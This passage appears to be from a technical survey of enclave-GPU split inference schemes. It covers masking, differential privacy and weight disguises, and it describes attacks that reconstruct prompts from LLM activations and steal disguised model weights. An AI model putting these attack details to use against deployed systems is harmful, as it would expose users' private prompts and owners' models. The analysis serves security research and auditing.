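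Slalom's privacy proof is a hybrid argument that replaces pseudorandom masks with truly random ones. Getting from a run on one input to a run on another takes two swaps, one to remove the generator and one to restore it. The operator's advantage in distinguishing the two inputs is therefore at most twice the best feasible advantage in distinguishing the generator's output from true randomness. Slalom generates its masks with AES in counter mode, which is standard and well studied.

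The argument holds only if the masks are uniform over the field, which a careless implementation can get wrong. A random 24-bit string has 2^24 possible values, three more than p, so reducing it modulo p makes 0, 1 and 2 twice as likely as any other mask. An operator with a guess at the input can compute every activation that the guess implies, subtract each one from the masked value, and count how often the result is 0, 1 or 2. Over the 9.1 million numbers in a VGG16 run, a correct guess gives about 3.3 such cases on average, and a guess that is wrong everywhere gives about 1.6. This is weak evidence, but a one-time pad should give none. An implementation can remove the bias by discarding any string whose value is p or more and drawing again.

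*MirageNet* calls the masks in its ConvShatter scheme one-time pads, but it specifies no finite field, modulus, quantization or mask distribution. The rest of the scheme uses real numbers, including secret coefficients between 0 and 1, and runs on standard GPU convolution libraries. The paper also reports identical accuracy with and without protection, to a hundredth of a percentage point, in all twelve combinations of network and dataset. That would be surprising after Slalom's rounding, but it is plausible for floating-point arithmetic with masks of moderate size. Unless the code supplies a field that the paper leaves out, an auditor should treat the masks as real-valued and assume they leak an unknown amount of information.

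### Gaussian noise calibrated to the activations

Another approach is to keep floating-point arithmetic, accept that the masks leak some information, and bound how much. *DarKnight* (2020) describes an early system of this kind. It bounds the mutual information, the number of bits one quantity reveals about another, and reports 1 bit for an image of a million pixels. For large networks, inference ran 12 times faster on average than in the enclave alone, with no loss of accuracy.

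SpliTEE, from September 2026, uses differential privacy, a family of guarantees that limit how much an output can reveal about any one item in the data. Here, the items are the tokens of a prompt. The version it uses comes from *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019). Imagine an observer who has to decide which of two prompts, identical except for one token, produced a masked array. The guarantee holds with parameter ε if this is at least as hard as deciding whether a single number came from a bell curve centered on 0 or one centered on ε, both with standard deviation 1. (The definition printed in SpliTEE gives the second curve a mean of 0 and a variance of ε. This looks like a misprint, since the noise formula fits the standard definition, which *Identification, Amplification and Measurement* (2022) also states.)

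At ε = 0 the observer can only guess. If both prompts are equally likely beforehand, the best possible observer is right 69% of the time at ε = 1 and 99.4% of the time at ε = 5.

The noise must be large enough to hide the biggest change that replacing a token could make to the array the enclave sends for that token. The size of this change is the sensitivity, Δ, which is the greatest Euclidean distance between any two possible values of the array. The enclave adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation Δ/ε to every number in the array.

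Batan Arachchige and colleagues derive a bound on Δ for each kind of offloaded input. Here α denotes the learned scales of the normalization step, and ‖α‖₄ is the fourth root of the sum of their fourth powers.

- After normalization, Δ ≤ 2√d · ‖α‖₄. A normalized array has a length of at most √d, and two arrays are furthest apart when they point in opposite directions.
- After attention, the bound is the same times ‖W‖, the most that the value projection's weights can stretch an array. Attention outputs a weighted average of value arrays, and an average can't be longer than the longest array in it.
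- Before the down projection, the model has multiplied two arrays together element by element, so the bound contains the square of √d · ‖α‖₄. With d = 3,072 and all learned scales equal to 1, the bound is about 19 million times the stretch factors of the two projections involved.

With the same numbers, the bound after normalization is 825, so at ε = 1 the enclave would add noise with a standard deviation of 825 to activations that are typically around 1. The noise for the down projection would be thousands of times larger, which is why SpliTEE leaves that projection in the enclave. Double precision would be precise enough for such noise, but it would increase the memory needed for the stored masks and corrections and the amount of data to transfer.

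The bound after normalization can be tightened. Scaling stretches an array by a factor of at most max|α|, so Δ ≤ 2√d · max|α| also holds, and max|α| is never greater than ‖α‖₄. If all the scales were equal, the tighter bound would reduce the noise by a factor of 7.4 at the same ε. Batan Arachchige and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is worst-case and that less noise may be enough.

### How the leak adds up

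Each masked array leaks a little information, and the total leakage is the square root of the sum of the squares of the individual leakages. A hundred arrays at ε = 1 each therefore give a total of √100 = 10. This is the total for a single offloaded operation on a 100-token prompt, even when the two prompts being compared differ in every token. A total of 10 is a weak guarantee because, in the worst case it allows, an observer choosing between the two prompts would be wrong only about three times in ten million.

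A whole conversation involves many more operations. Llama 3.2 3B has 28 blocks, and in each block SpliTEE sends the GPU three different inputs per token. If projections with the same input share a mask, a 100-token prompt with a 200-token answer exposes about 25,000 masked arrays. At ε = 1 for each array, the total ε is about 159, which makes the formal guarantee practically meaningless.

Batan Arachchige and colleagues acknowledge that a precise guarantee would cover every offloaded operation, block and generated token. They state theirs for a single operation because covering everything would take an "overwhelming amount of noise", and they point out that their own prompt-reconstruction attack fails at ε = 1. This result is evidence about only one attack, so it doesn't replace the protection against all attacks that makes differential privacy attractive.

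Slalom's leak doesn't build up this way. Its guarantee covers all the layers of a run together, and further runs with fresh masks increase only an attacker's negligible chance of breaking the generator that produces the masks.

SpliTEE's guarantee also assumes exact Gaussian noise, which computers do not produce. Because of rounding, some floating-point results are possible for one input but not for another, so an attacker who sees one can rule an input out. *Optimal Pure Differentially Private Sparse Histograms in Deterministic Linear Time* (2025) traces this attack to Mironov in 2012. *Are We There Yet?* (2021) showed that it works against the Gaussian samplers in NumPy, PyTorch and Go. To counter this attack, Google's privacy libraries draw noise from a discrete distribution and round to a fixed step, according to *Precision-based attacks and interval refining* (2022). But *Are We There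 Yet?* also found that the running time of discrete samplers, including Google's, reveals something about the size of the noise.

Batan Arachchige and colleagues analyze rounding only as a source of errors in the model's output. But the input to the first projection depends on a single token, so an operator who knows the model has only 128,256 candidate tokens to test against each masked array. It is unclear whether this attack would work at SpliTEE's noise levels. A builder should still round activations and noise to a common step before adding them.

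### How much noise floating point can take

When the enclave subtracts a large correction from a large GPU result, the rounding errors in both remain in the small difference. For one output, with weights w, activations x and mask η, Batan Arachchige and colleagues bound the error by

γ · Σ |wᵢ| (|xᵢ| + |xᵢ + ηᵢ| + |ηᵢ|) + u · Σ |wᵢ| |xᵢ|,

plus a negligible term. Here u is the relative rounding error of a single operation, 2^−24 for 32-bit floats, and γ is approximately d · u. The mask dominates the sum, so halving ε doubles the error. In practice they replace d with ⌈log₂ d⌉ + 1, which is 13 instead of 3,072, because adding numbers in pairs accumulates less error than adding them one after another.

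They tested this version on 169,000 outputs per setting. On average it was about 4.3 times the actual error, but the error exceeded it on roughly a tenth of individual outputs, because real libraries don't add numbers in the assumed order. It is a good estimate for planning but not a guarantee.

The number format affects the bound only through u, which is 65,536 times larger for bfloat16 than for 32-bit floats. When the noise is around 825, neighboring bfloat16 numbers are 4 apart, so typical activations would be lost to rounding. SpliTEE therefore has to send its masked arrays in at least 32-bit precision, and the GPU cannot use the faster 16-bit arithmetic.

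To find out how much error a model tolerates, the researchers scaled the errors up artificially and compared the answers with those of an unmasked run. Semantic similarity, a numerical measure of how close two texts are in meaning, was 94% at a mean error of 0.001, 83% at 0.01 and 10% at 0.02. A full guarantee, which would bring the total for the conversation above down from 159 to 1, would take 159 times as much noise. Scaling up their two measurements of the error at ε = 1 gives a mean error between 0.018 and 0.033. Similarity in their test was 21% at 0.018 and 3% at 0.03, so the model would be useless. If the learned scales were equal, the tighter sensitivity bound would reduce the error to between 0.002 and 0.005, where similarity was around 90%.

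### SpliTEE and Slalom on language models

Batan Arachchige and colleagues compared SpliTEE with a version of Slalom that they adapted to offload the same projections. For output quality, they had Llama 3.2 3B generate 200 tokens for each of 100 prompts, always choosing the most likely next token, and compared the results with those of the unprotected model:

| Masks | Identical answers | Matching tokens | Semantic similarity |
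|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, ε = 1/√n for n tokens (0.077 on average) | 10% | 42.55% | 95.56% |
| Gaussian, ε = 0.5 | 67% | 85.43% | 99.36% |
| Gaussian, ε = 1 | 84% | 91.49% | 99.67% |
| Gaussian, ε = 5 | 98% | 99.41% | 99.96% |
| Gaussian, ε = 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Adapted Slalom | 0% | 20.22% | 93.11% |

When two candidate tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny error can reverse their ranking and change the rest of the text, but the new answer is not necessarily worse. In the one example printed in full, about the opening of a railway station, every version gives the correct date. There is no corresponding table for Qwen3 4B, and there are no scores on tasks with right and wrong answers.

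The speed tests used 45 prompts of about 100 tokens each, in batches of 15, and ran each configuration once. On Llama, the TDX enclave alone took 14 times as long as the unprotected GPU on average, and SpliTEE took 8.4 times as long. Masking accounts for little of SpliTEE's slowdown, since at ε = 1 it added 8% to the time of a split without masks. Most of the remaining slowdown comes from splitting the work. The gain was larger on Qwen, where generating 800 tokens took almost 83 seconds in the enclave alone and at most 36 seconds with SpliTEE.

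On Llama, SpliTEE was faster than the adapted Slalom by 2 seconds at 400 tokens and almost 5 seconds at 800. Its largest advantage was 43%. Slalom converts numbers to field elements and back around every offloaded operation, which SpliTEE does not have to do.

The baseline differs from the original Slalom in ways that affect both comparisons. It uses a smaller prime, 10,485,767, and leaves out the checks on the GPU's results. The researchers describe its quantization as 8-bit, but in Slalom, 8 is the number of bits after the binary point, and a value can have more bits before it. They also describe its GPU arithmetic as single-precision. A masked input can be as large as 10 million, so its product with even a small integer weight can exceed 2^24, above which single precision cannot represent every integer exactly. Unless the code works around this, some of the lost quality comes from rounding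 errors that Slalom's design avoids, and a correct version in double precision would probably run more slowly.

A builder can tune Slalom's accuracy loss by choosing a finer scale and a larger prime, although Batan Arachchige and colleagues also say that this loss, unlike theirs, is not tunable. With 12 bits after the binary point instead of 8, a prime near 2^32 keeps the permitted range at ±128. If the weights are smaller than 1, each product is at most 2^44, so a GPU working in double precision can add 512 products before reducing the sum. A 3,072-number projection then needs six reductions per output instead of one. Rounding errors would shrink by a factor of 16, and the masks would still be one-time pads.

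## Deciding which intermediate values to mask

The number format and mask distribution determine how well a mask hides a value, but the builder also has to choose which values to mask. Masking and unmasking took up much of Slalom's running time, so several later designs send some activations to the GPU unmasked.

### The safe rule

Every value that depends on the secret should either stay in the enclave or get its own independent, uniform mask before it leaves. The values the GPU receives are then jointly uniform, meaning every possible sequence of them is equally likely, whatever the secret is.

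Each activation may depend on everything that has happened so far in the run, including wrong answers from the GPU. But the enclave draws each new mask independently of all that, so every masked array is uniform whatever came before it. This reasoning is behind the privacy theorem that Tramèr and Boneh prove for Slalom.

Masked values must be uniform jointly as well as individually. Suppose two activations are 20 and 60, modulo 97. With independent masks, the GPU may receive any of 97² = 9,409 pairs, all equally likely. With one shared mask, each number is still uniform, but only 97 pairs are possible, and in all of them the second number is 40 more than the first, modulo 97. Testing the masked values one at a time would not detect this difference.

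In the cloud, every activation depends on the user's input and needs protection. On a phone, the activations inside the network depend on the hidden weights. The disguised weights on the GPU also depend on the hidden weights and aren't uniformly random, so masking the activations isn't enough to prove that the hidden weights are safe.

### Reading a prompt from unmasked activations

Batan Arachchige and colleagues tested what an operator learns if the enclave doesn't apply masks. Their attacker has the model's weights and can run it on any text. They ran 2,000 public texts through Llama 3.2 3B and recorded the arrays that entered the selected projections. They then trained a second copy of Llama to reconstruct each text from its arrays, using a small network to convert the arrays into a form the copy accepts. For the masked tests, they trained the attacker on arrays with the same kind of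 noise. They tested the attack on 500 prompts from a different dataset. In the results below, F1 combines the share of recovered tokens that are correct with the share of original tokens recovered.

| What the attacker sees | Token F1 | Semantic similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Unmasked input to the first block's query, key and value projections | 70.30% | 79.87% |
| Unmasked inputs to all the offloaded projections in the first block | 71.20% | 82.19% |
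| Unmasked input to the final projection, which scores the next token | 55.15% | 77.13% |
| Query, key and value input with noise at ε = 1 | 15.91% | 5.29% |
| All the offloaded inputs in the first block at ε = 1,000 | 13.16% | 6.55% |
| The same at ε = 2,500 | About 63% | 78.41% |

Two unrelated prompts from the test set have an average F1 of 20.71%, so a score of 15% means the attacker recovered nothing useful. The researchers also asked GPT-5.4 to repair the attacker's broken sentences without showing it the originals. For the unmasked query, key and value input, the repair raised the similarity from about 80% to almost 90%. At ε = 1, it made no meaningful difference.

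The 80% figure understates the leak. The input to the first projections depends on a single token, so an operator can compute it in advance for every token in the vocabulary and look up each unmasked array in that list. This should recover nearly the whole prompt without any training.

The same lookup is also a harder test of the noise. If all the learned scales are equal and the arrays of two different tokens are roughly perpendicular, the arrays are about 78 apart. At ε = 1,000 the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.825, so the closest entry in the list would almost always be the right token, even though the trained attacker failed completely at that setting. The lookup would still identify most tokens at ε = 100. At ε = 1 the noise is a thousand times larger than at ε = 1,000, and an operator choosing between two equally likely tokens from one masked array would be right only about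 52% of the time. The noise at ε = 1 is therefore enough to protect a single array against this test. But Batan Arachchige and colleagues infer a large safety margin from the failure at ε = 1,000, and much of that margin is due to the weakness of their attacker.

### Unmasking the deeper layers

A network's early activations look much like its input, while later ones are more abstract. *Privacy-Preserving Inference in Machine Learning Services Using Trusted Execution Environments* presents Origami, a system based on this observation. Origami masks the first layers of VGG16 as Slalom does, then runs the remaining layers on the GPU without masks.

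To decide where to stop masking, the system's designers attacked one layer after another with a conditional generative adversarial network, which is a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator learns to reconstruct the input image from the layer's activations. The discriminator receives the activations with either the real image or a reconstruction, and learns to tell which it is. The designers trained each pair on ImageNet photographs for 150 passes, which took 1.5 to 7 days on one GPU. They scored the reconstructions by structural similarity, where 0 means that two images have no structure in common.

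The generator rebuilt images well from layers 1 and 2, failed at layer 3, a max-pooling layer, and succeeded again at layer 4. It failed at layer 6, also a max-pooling layer, and similarity stayed below 0.2 for all layers past layer 7. Because the attack can succeed again after failing at one layer, Origami's selection procedure accepts a stopping point only if the attack also fails at the next two layers. For VGG16, Origami masks four convolutions and leaves nine convolutions and three fully connected layers unmasked. It ran 12.7 times faster than the enclave alone, compared with 10 times for Slalom. On the larger VGG19, Origami was 15.1 times faster and Slalom 11 times.

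The result at layer 3 shows that a failed attack is weak evidence that a layer's output is safe to expose. Layer 4 computes its output from layer 3's output and a set of weights. If masking stopped at layer 3, layer 4 would run unmasked and the operator would have its output too. Anything the generator could recover from layer 4 was therefore already available at layer 3, but the generator failed to find it. Checking two more layers catches this case, but a better attack could still succeed at layer 6. That layer's output is large enough to hold the image, with 401,408 numbers compared with the image's 150,528.

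Although a successful attack proves that activations leak, a failed one shows only that one attacker, with a particular amount of data and training, didn't find a leak. The operator can also store the activations and try again when better attacks appear.

Structural similarity is also a narrow measure of privacy, because an attacker may want one fact about an image rather than a good copy of it. Origami exposes the classification to the operator, since the GPU runs the last layers without masks. In the Origami paper's example, a health care provider submits patients' medical images, so the classification could be a diagnosis.

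Later attacks on language models did reach deep layers. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) recovered a 4,112-token medical prompt from the middle layer of Llama 3 8B, with a token F1 of 86.88% and a semantic similarity of 95.19%. Their attack on shallow layers starts with a guess at the prompt's embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens at the model's input. It runs the model up to the observed layer and repeatedly adjusts the guess until the activations match those observed. It then replaces each embedding with the closest embedding of a real token. This can fail in deep layers because the gradients that guide the adjustments explode. For those layers, the researchers restrict the guess to combinations of a set of base vectors, which leaves fewer numbers to adjust.

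On the same model, an older method produced text that shared no tokens with the prompt, even from the first layer. A designer who relied on that method could have concluded that masking one layer was enough.

An attacker doesn't necessarily need the model's weights. Dong and colleagues also trained a translation model to turn activations into text, and it reached an F1 of 81.6% on prompts of about 1,000 tokens. They tested quantization, dropout, noise on the input embeddings and Laplace noise as defenses, but none stopped their attacks without badly damaging the model's output. Noise damages the output when it stays in the computation, but in split inference the enclave subtracts its effect.

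This doesn't prove that an attack on layer 6 of VGG16 would work, because image classifiers discard information in ways that language models don't. But a layer's depth alone is no longer a good reason to leave its intermediate values unmasked.

### What an attacker learns by comparing values

A value that seems harmless by itself can give away a secret when the attacker has something to compare it with.

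TransLinkGuard hides weights on a user's device by putting them in a secret order, and the enclave has to shuffle some activations to match. As Saini and colleagues describe, the GPU has already seen one of these activations in its normal order. Suppose it is (4, 9, 1) and the enclave sends back (9, 1, 4). An attacker can see where each number went and use that to put the weights back in order. In Llama 3 8B the array has 14,336 numbers, too many to guess the order, but an attacker can recover it at once by sorting both arrays and lining them up, using a second input to separate any equal numbers. TransLinkGuard therefore adds a mask before shuffling, to hide the order and not the activation, which the device's owner can already see. With the mask (50, 3, 77) the array becomes (54, 12, 78), and the GPU receives (12, 78, 54). All six possible orders are equally consistent with those numbers.

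Unmasked inputs and outputs also reveal the weights of a linear layer. Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, and the owner sees that (1, 2) gives 8 and (3, 1) gives 9. The equations w₁ + 2w₂ = 8 and 3w₁ + w₂ = 9 have one solution, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3. Convolutions are even easier to solve because they use the same weights at every point. With a 3 × 3 window and 64 input channels, each output channel has 576 weights, and a 224 × 224 grid supplies 50,176 equations. One image is usually enough, even if a ReLU has replaced half the outputs with zeros.

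A single unmasked activation is dangerous on a phone, where the owner chooses the network's input. If the enclave sends the first layer's output to the GPU unmasked, the owner knows both the input and the output of that layer and can solve for its weights. The owner can then compute the second layer's input for any image, so an unmasked output from the second layer exposes that layer's weights as well.

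Shared masks expose the difference between similar inputs, such as successive frames of a video. Suppose a row of four pixels is (20, 20, 60, 20), where the 60 is a bright object on a gray background. In the next frame the object has moved one pixel to the right, giving (20, 20, 20, 60). If the enclave adds the mask (5, 81, 44, 30) to both frames, the GPU receives (25, 4, 7, 50) and then (25, 4, 64, 90) modulo 97. Subtracting the first from the second gives (0, 0, 57, 40), where 57 stands for −40. The background is unchanged at the zeros, and the object moved between the other two positions. If the operator knows one frame, perhaps of an empty room, it can work out every other frame that used the same mask. Related algebraic attacks work on masks that the enclave builds from a small stored set.

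### Schemes that mask only selected activations

Refreshing masks slows inference on small devices. *TensorShield* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that refreshing ShadowNet's masks added 160% to the running time of MobileNet on a phone development board, and 150% to that of ResNet. TensorShield therefore masks only some of the activations that pass between the enclave and the rest of the device.

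It selects them by how much they help with membership inference, an attack that determines whether a particular example was in the training data. The researchers consider it unnecessary to hide the user's input, because the network runs on the user's own device. For each activation, they compare the network's internal values on training examples with those on other examples. If p and q are the two distributions, the score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

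JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), with m = (p + q)/2.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The score is 0 if p and q are the same and 1 if they don't overlap at all. The researchers first drop every activation that scores below 0.1. They then mask the rest, starting with the highest score, until a membership attack is at most about one percentage point more accurate than it would be with the whole network in the enclave.

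An auditor can repeat this procedure, which is an advantage. But an activation that scores just below the 0.1 threshold can still help an attacker. Suppose an activation is high for 68% of training examples and for 32% of other examples. Its score is 0.096, so the first step would drop it. An attacker who guesses "training example" whenever it is high and "other" whenever it is low would be right 68% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Sun and colleagues found that activations below the threshold typically didn't affect their attack's accuracy, but another attack might make better use of them.

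The selection rule also does not account for what activations reveal about weights. TensorShield protects the weights that matter most for copying the model by keeping them in the enclave or disguising them. If the activations on both sides of such a layer score low for membership, the rule allows both to cross unmasked, and the owner can try to solve for the weights. TensorShield assumes that an attacker can make only a limited number of queries, at most 1% of the size of the training set. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, that is 500 queries. A single 32 × 32 image can supply up to 1,024 equations for each output channel of an early convolution, so this limit gives little protection.

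In the TensorShield paper's tests, TensorShield protected the model and its training data almost as well as running everything in the enclave. It was 5.85 times faster on average than GroupCover, which disguises every linear layer. Only part of that speedup comes from using fewer masks, since TensorShield also shields fewer weights and chooses the faster processor for each layer.

Zheng and colleagues write that the enclave in ConvShatter, their edge scheme, masks "selected intermediates" to prevent reconstruction through side channels or correlations, but they give no rule for selecting them. Their inference algorithm has no selection step and just masks the input. Their security tests cover model copying, matching the disguised weights to those of a public model, detecting decoys, and fine-tuning with limited data. None of these attacks involves reconstructing an activation, so the results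 can't show whether the selection is adequate.

The choice of which values to mask matters because ConvShatter also shuffles the channels between layers. If the GPU receives the same activation unmasked in both normal and shuffled order, an attacker on the GPU can recover the shuffle, as in the TransLinkGuard example. An auditor should list every array that the actual code sends out of the enclave and check that each one has its own mask.

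### What masks never hide

Even if the enclave masks every value, the operator can see the size of each array and when it arrives. This reveals little for an image classifier, because the enclave can resize every image to the same dimensions and the network then runs the same layers on each one.

The operator can learn more when the network is a language model. The masked array for a prompt has one row per token, and each new token of the answer starts another round of exchanges, so the operator can count the tokens in both. If a medical service replies to a screening question with either a short "no" or a page of advice, the operator can infer the result from the length of the reply. The enclave can avoid this by padding prompts and answers to a few fixed lengths. Uniform masks make the padding rows indistinguishable from real ones, so the only drawback is the extra computation. Padding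 a 100-token prompt to 128 tokens, for example, adds 28% to the work in the projections.

Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many alternative sets of weights, and the choice depends on the activations. The GPU has to be told which weights to use, so the operator learns the choice even if the activations are masked. To hide it, the enclave would have to send masked arrays through all the alternatives, which would lose much of the computation saved by using only a few.

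The operator can also measure how long the enclave takes between exchanges. If the enclave performs the same steps for every input of a given size, the timing should reveal little beyond that size. Zheng and colleagues specify that unmasking takes constant time and that the enclave's code avoids branches that depend on the data, but they leave hardening against timing and power measurements to future work.

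Turning a token into an embedding does depend on the data, because the token determines which row of a table the enclave reads. In Llama 3.2 3B, a row takes 6,144 bytes in a 16-bit format, which is more than a 4 KB memory page. SGX lets the host observe which pages an enclave uses, so a host could recover much of the prompt from these reads without looking at the GPU. Reading the whole table every time would hide which row the enclave needs, but the table is 788 MB.

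Masks also don't limit what the final answer reveals. In the cloud, anyone the user shows the answer to, and any service that acts on it, may learn something about the input. Dong and colleagues cite earlier attacks that reconstructed prompts from a model's output scores, or from its output text alone. On a phone, the owner can use the answers to train an imitation of the model. Sun and colleagues accept this risk. They aim to leave an attacker no better off than if the whole network ran in the enclave and returned only its predicted labels.

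## Hiding the model's weights as well

Input masks leave a layer's weights W in plain form on the GPU. If the GPU is in a phone or a customer's server, the device's owner can read them. *ShadowNet* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier finding that 41% of the models in mobile apps weren't encrypted. Encrypting the model file doesn't help much, because the app has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Edge designs therefore give the GPU a transformed version of W and keep the key in the enclave.

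A one-time pad on the weights, the obvious transformation, would take too much computation to remove. If the GPU holds W + F, where F is a secret random table, it returns xW + xF for an input x. As with the two secret factors in attention, the enclave can't prepare xF in advance, and computing it online would be as much work as computing xW.

Designers have therefore looked for transformations that the enclave can undo with little computation. Multiplying an n × n table of weights by the inputs for l tokens takes about n²l multiplications. Most of the schemes that Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) compare in *Game of Arrows* need only about nl to restore the output. They need so few because their keys are much smaller than the weights, but small keys also leave much of the original weights' structure in the disguised weights.

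### Scaling, extra filters, splitting and shuffling

*SOTER* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2022) multiplies all the weights of a layer by one secret number μ. The GPU returns x(μW), and the enclave divides by μ to get xW. With weights (2, −1) and μ = 3, the GPU holds (6, −3). By default, each eligible layer has an 80% chance of going to the GPU, and the enclave runs the others.

SOTER has no additive mask, so it needs another way to keep the GPU's owner from working out the secret number μ. Suppose a layer on the GPU produces μy, and the enclave removes μ, applies a ReLU and sends back the result. Wherever y is positive, the owner sees both μy and y and can divide to get μ. SOTER therefore multiplies the enclave's output by a second secret number, so that the ratio reveals neither number. A fresh additive mask would also prevent the comparison, but SOTER lets the GPU run some ReLUs, and an additive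 mask can't be removed after a ReLU.

The more serious weakness is that only one number per layer, the scaling factor μ, is secret, so the weights on the GPU are still in the right proportion to one another within each layer. For positive μ, ReLU(μy) = μ·ReLU(y), so a chain of disguised layers without biases ranks the possible labels exactly as the original layers would.

ShadowNet hides more. It replaces each kernel w, the set of weights that produces one output channel, with

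ŵ = λw + f,

where λ is a secret number for that kernel and f is a random filter of the same shape. The enclave needs the filter's output in order to subtract it, so ShadowNet stores the filters on the GPU too and shuffles them among the disguised kernels. In the designers' example, a layer with 64 kernels becomes one with 76, so 12 filters each serve several kernels. The enclave knows which filter belongs to which kernel. It subtracts the filter's output and divides by λ.

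If w = (2, −1), λ = 3 and f = (4, 5), the GPU holds λw + f = (10, 2) and f = (4, 5). For the input (3, 5) it returns 40 and 37, and (40 − 37)/3 gives the correct output, 1. With the input mask (10, 7) added, the GPU receives (13, 12) and returns 154 and 112. The enclave computes (154 − 112)/3 = 14 and subtracts the correction 2·10 − 7 = 13, which again gives 1. Saini and colleagues' summary of ShadowNet subtracts the correction before dividing, which would give 9.67 here. That order works only if the builder computes the correction with λw instead of w.

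The input mask stops the owner from collecting a layer's true inputs and outputs and using them to solve for its weights. ShadowNet leaves the network's first input and final output unmasked because the owner knows both. ShadowNet draws its masks from an interval of real numbers, so they aren't one-time pads, although Saini and colleagues call them that.

Sun and colleagues prove that an observer who sees a disguised kernel can't tell which of the possible original kernels produced it. The proof assumes that all the candidates are equally likely beforehand, which isn't true if the device's owner can download a similar model. They conjecture, but don't prove, that stealing a protected model takes about as many queries as stealing one that the owner can only query. In their tests on a phone development board, ShadowNet increased the running time on the CPU by 61% to 221%.

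SLIP splits the weight table into a sum, W = W_D + W_E. The GPU holds W_D and the enclave keeps W_E. As Saini and colleagues describe it, the enclave masks x as usual, recovers xW_D with a stored correction, and adds xW_E, which it has to compute itself. The split therefore saves work only if multiplying by W_E takes little computation, for instance because W_E has low rank, meaning that it is the product of two thin tables. For a 4,096 × 4,096 table of rank 16, the enclave would do 1/128 as many multiplications as for a full one. The mask protects W_E but not W_D. Without it, the owner could work out W_E from the layer's inputs and outputs.

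TransLinkGuard changes only the order of the weights. In the attention projections, activations arrive in a secret order π and the rows of the weight matrix W are stored in the same order, so the two permutations cancel: (xπ)(πᵀW) = xW. The down projection uses a second secret order ρ. The GPU holds ρᵀW, and the enclave adds a mask m to the activations a and sends (a + m)ρ. The GPU returns (a + m)W, and the enclave subtracts mW to get aW. The mask serves only to hide ρ, and it fails to do so if the enclave makes its masks from a small stored set.

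### Matching disguised weights to a public model

Companies usually make a large model by fine-tuning a public one on private data, which changes the weights only a little. An attacker can download the public model and use it as an approximation of the private one.

The attack compares the directions of kernels using cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two lists of numbers divided by the product of their magnitudes. It is 1 if the lists point the same way and close to 0 for most unrelated lists with many entries. Suppose a public kernel is (2.1, −1), fine-tuning changes it to (2, −1), and SOTER's scaling turns that into (6, −3). The similarity between the public kernel and the disguised one is 0.9998. Scaling changes only a list's magnitude and shuffling changes only its place in the table, so neither affects its direction.

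Wang and colleagues call their version ArrowMatch. In their measurements, the cosine distance (1 minus the similarity) between a fine-tuned list of weights and the public list it came from was 0.0006, compared with 0.80 for the next closest public list. ArrowMatch pairs each disguised list with the closest public one, rescales it to the public list's length, and then briefly trains the reassembled model on less than 1% as much data as the original was trained on.

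They tested it on BERT-Base, GPT2-Base, GPT2-XL and ViT-Base, with four text datasets and three image datasets. Besides the schemes above, they included TSQP, which also retrains the model to look less like the public model it came from, and Tempo, which scales and shuffles. The table gives the stolen model's accuracy divided by that of an imitation trained by a black-box attacker, who sees only the network's answers.

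| Scheme | Training from the disguised weights as they are | After ArrowMatch |
|---|---|---|
| SOTER | 0.62 | 1.68 |
| TSQP | 0.62 | 1.64 |
| TransLinkGuard | 0.68 | 1.68 |
| Tempo | 0.62 | 1.68 |
| ShadowNet | 0.65 | 1.67 |

Stealing an unprotected model scored 1.70, so these disguises gave almost no protection. On CIFAR-100 images, for example, the black-box attacker's copy of ViT-Base was 44% accurate, the copy taken from TransLinkGuard was 90% accurate, and the copy of the unprotected model was 93% accurate. ArrowMatch doesn't use activations for matching, so even perfect input masks wouldn't have made a difference.

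ShadowNet's random filters change the kernels' directions, but the GPU also holds the filters. An attacker can subtract each kernel in a layer from every other and look for differences that point the same way as a public kernel. A layer with 76 kernels has only 5,700 differences to try. SLIP wasn't in the test, but it has a related problem when the private model has a public ancestor, because subtracting W_D from the public table leaves W_E plus the small change from fine-tuning.

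A model trained from scratch has no public ancestor to match. Wang and colleagues accept that lightweight schemes may be viable there.

### Mixing kernels together

*GroupCover* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the weights into groups of kernels, replaces each kernel with a secret combination of all the kernels in its group, and then shuffles the result. For a group W⁽ⁱ⁾ and a secret invertible matrix Aᵢ, the GPU holds AᵢW⁽ⁱ⁾, and the enclave applies Aᵢ⁻¹ to the outputs.

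For example, the kernels (2, −1) and (1, 3) might become

1·(2, −1) + 2·(1, 3) = (4, 5) and 3·(2, −1) + 1·(1, 3) = (7, 0).

For the input (3, 5), the GPU returns 37 and 21. The enclave solves the two equations to get the true outputs, 1 and 18. The input mask passes through the mixing unchanged, so the enclave can subtract the usual correction rW after unmixing the outputs. The mask is necessary because an owner who saw both the mixed and true outputs could solve for Aᵢ.

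No kernel keeps its direction, but the enclave has to do more work. With groups of 32 kernels, it does 32 multiplications for every output. Zhang and colleagues report an overhead of 19% compared with an unprotected model. Wang and colleagues considered the overhead too high for their comparison of lightweight schemes.

They proposed a cheaper alternative, ArrowCloak, which scales each list of weights and adds a multiple of one shared secret list v:

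w̄ᵢ = pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv.

The enclave computes xv once per token, subtracts qᵢ times that number from each output, and divides by pᵢ. This brought ArrowMatch's average score down to 1.10. Wang and colleagues also argued that recovering the weights is as hard as Learning with Errors (LWE), the standard cryptographic problem of solving linear equations with small random errors.

*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* refutes that argument and breaks the scheme. To inherit the hardness of LWE, ArrowCloak would need a proof that anyone who can break it can also solve LWE, but Wang and colleagues had only rewritten their scheme in a form that resembles LWE. ArrowCloak pushes every list in the same direction, so that direction stands out in the table as a whole. The attacker finds it with a singular value decomposition, a standard way to identify a table's dominant directions, removes it from both the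 disguised and the public weights, and then matches what is left. Across six combinations of model and task, this recovered at least 99.92% of the pairings. The rebuilt classifiers agreed with the originals on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs, and the attack required no queries to the protected model.

Adding more secret directions makes the attack less effective. On BERT-Base with a two-class task, agreement fell from 95.5% with 64 directions to 48% with 512, which is no better than guessing. But with 512 directions, the enclave would need 512 × (768 + 768) multiplications per token for one of BERT's 768 × 768 tables, a third more than if it computed the whole layer itself.

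### ConvShatter

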